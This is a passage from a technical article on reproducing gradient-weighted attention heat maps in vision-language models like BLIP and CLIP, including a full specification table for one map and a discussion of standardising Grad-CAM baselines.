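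If the two phrases produced nearly the same map, the same object would be selected both times, and we would expect a result that far below chance. Part of the similarity may come from the words the phrases share, as it does for CLIP's prompts in general. The low score therefore doesn't directly measure whether CLIP can tell the two relations apart.

Zeng and colleagues train the model to reduce the overlap between the maps of two phrases that describe different objects in the same picture. They multiply the two maps patch by patch and use the average product as a loss. ALBEF's pass rate on relations rose from 29.2% to 38.7%, and CLIP's from 9.2% to 13.2%.

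Here the unstated position of the ReLU affects what the model learns. If the program averages the heads before applying the ReLU, the model can lower the loss by making negative contributions in one head cancel positive ones in another. Clamping each head first prevents this. The test also measures the same kind of map that the training changes, so some of the gain may reflect changes in the maps rather than in how well the model handles relations. Comparing matching scores for correct and swapped phrases would help to separate the two.

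A map can also be the starting point for another model. Wall and colleagues describe a camouflaged-object detector that uses a gradient-weighted cross-attention map as its first location prompt. If computing the map at a different layer moved the bright area from the hidden animal to the leaves around it, the later stages would start from the wrong location.

Systems like these have an advantage over illustrations because they produce a number that others can try to match. If a rebuilt PnP-OVSS reaches an overlap of 6% instead of 30%, its builder knows something is wrong. A heat map published only as a figure doesn't allow this check, so a reader who produces a different picture can't easily tell whether the difference comes from the model or the method.

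### A complete specification

Wall and colleagues ask authors to state which tensor and layer they use, which score they differentiate, how they treat tokens that have no position in the image, how they combine heads and tokens, and how they turn the result into an image. A reader also needs the exact checkpoint and inputs to reproduce a map from a vision-language model. The following table specifies one map for the word "dog". It uses the checkpoint, target score and weighting from the audit's BLIP example, which covers every word and layer.

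| What to state | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | BLIP-base for image-text matching, Hugging Face checkpoint Salesforce/blip-itm-base-coco |
| Image input | The whole photograph, resized to 384 × 384 pixels |
| Text input | "a dog on a white bed", without a full stop |
| Target score | The match logit $z_+$, before the softmax |
| Attribution tensor | Cross-attention weights from text tokens to image tokens, after the attention softmax |
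| Layer | The eighth of 12, counting from one at the input end |
| Heads | All 12, with one pooled weight each |
| Token handling | Take the row for "dog", drop the column for the image's [CLS] token, and arrange the other 576 values in a 24 × 24 grid, row by row from the top left |
| Averaging and clamping | Average each head's gradients over the patches, multiply by its attention, add up the heads, then set negative values to zero |
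| Resizing | Enlarge to the photograph's size by bilinear interpolation, then rescale to the range from 0 to 1 |

Before resizing, this is the pooled formula given earlier for a single word's map, with $z_+$ as the score, 576 patches and 12 heads.

A reader could work out some of these entries if they were missing. The image and patch sizes determine the grid, which excludes the image's [CLS] token. Adding or averaging the heads gives the same final map here, because the final rescaling removes the constant factor.

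The layer and the order of averaging and clamping can't be recovered in this way, and omitting either one prevents reproduction. If a paper omits the layer, there are 12 candidate maps for "dog", and the last is blank because the word has no gradient there. If it gives the layer but states only that gradients were combined with attention over the heads, any of the four procedures compared earlier could have been used, and they can produce different brightest patches. If it omits both details, there are up to 45 different maps, four for each of the first 11 layers and the blank one.

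### One convention or many

Wall and colleagues argue that different tensors suit different questions, and they don't recommend a particular adaptation. They want authors to describe their choice precisely and claim no more than it supports. A map from cross-attention, for example, shows which image tokens matter in relation to a text, so authors shouldn't present it as a general map of what is important to the model. Authors who are short of space can cite a paper that defines the whole procedure, if they state any changes. Wall and colleagues also ask reviewers to treat "Grad-CAM on a ViT" as an incomplete description, and to be especially strict when a medical paper uses heat maps as evidence that a model is reliable.

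There is still a case for a fixed convention, at least in comparisons between methods. Chefer and colleagues' Grad-CAM baseline uses attention heads as channels, Zhao and colleagues' uses patch tokens, and Xiong and colleagues' uses unspecified hidden states. All three appear in results tables as "Grad-CAM", so a new method that beats "Grad-CAM" in three papers may have beaten a different baseline in each. In the audit's terrier example, one classifier yields well over 100 plausible maps, which gives authors a lot of room to choose a flattering picture or a weak baseline. A convention that everyone followed would remove that freedom, even if it weren't the best adaptation.

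Settings don't carry over well between models. The search by Luo and colleagues chose the eighth of 12 cross-attention layers for BLIP but the second of six for BridgeTower, another fusion encoder. A rule such as "use the middle layer" would miss both. For BLIP, averaging the heads gave an overlap of 12.9% at layer 6 and 13.7% at layer 7, about half that of layer 8. A rule based on the best localisation would favour maps that outline objects over maps that explain the score. A convention would also have to differ between model families, since CLIP has no cross-attention and LLaVA has no matching score.

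A convention that covered only baselines would avoid much of this. For each family of models, benchmark designers could fix one target score, tensor and weighting, and choose the layer by applying a published rule to a separate set of images. Authors could then add other versions that suit their question, each with its own specification, and readers could still compare the baseline map across papers.
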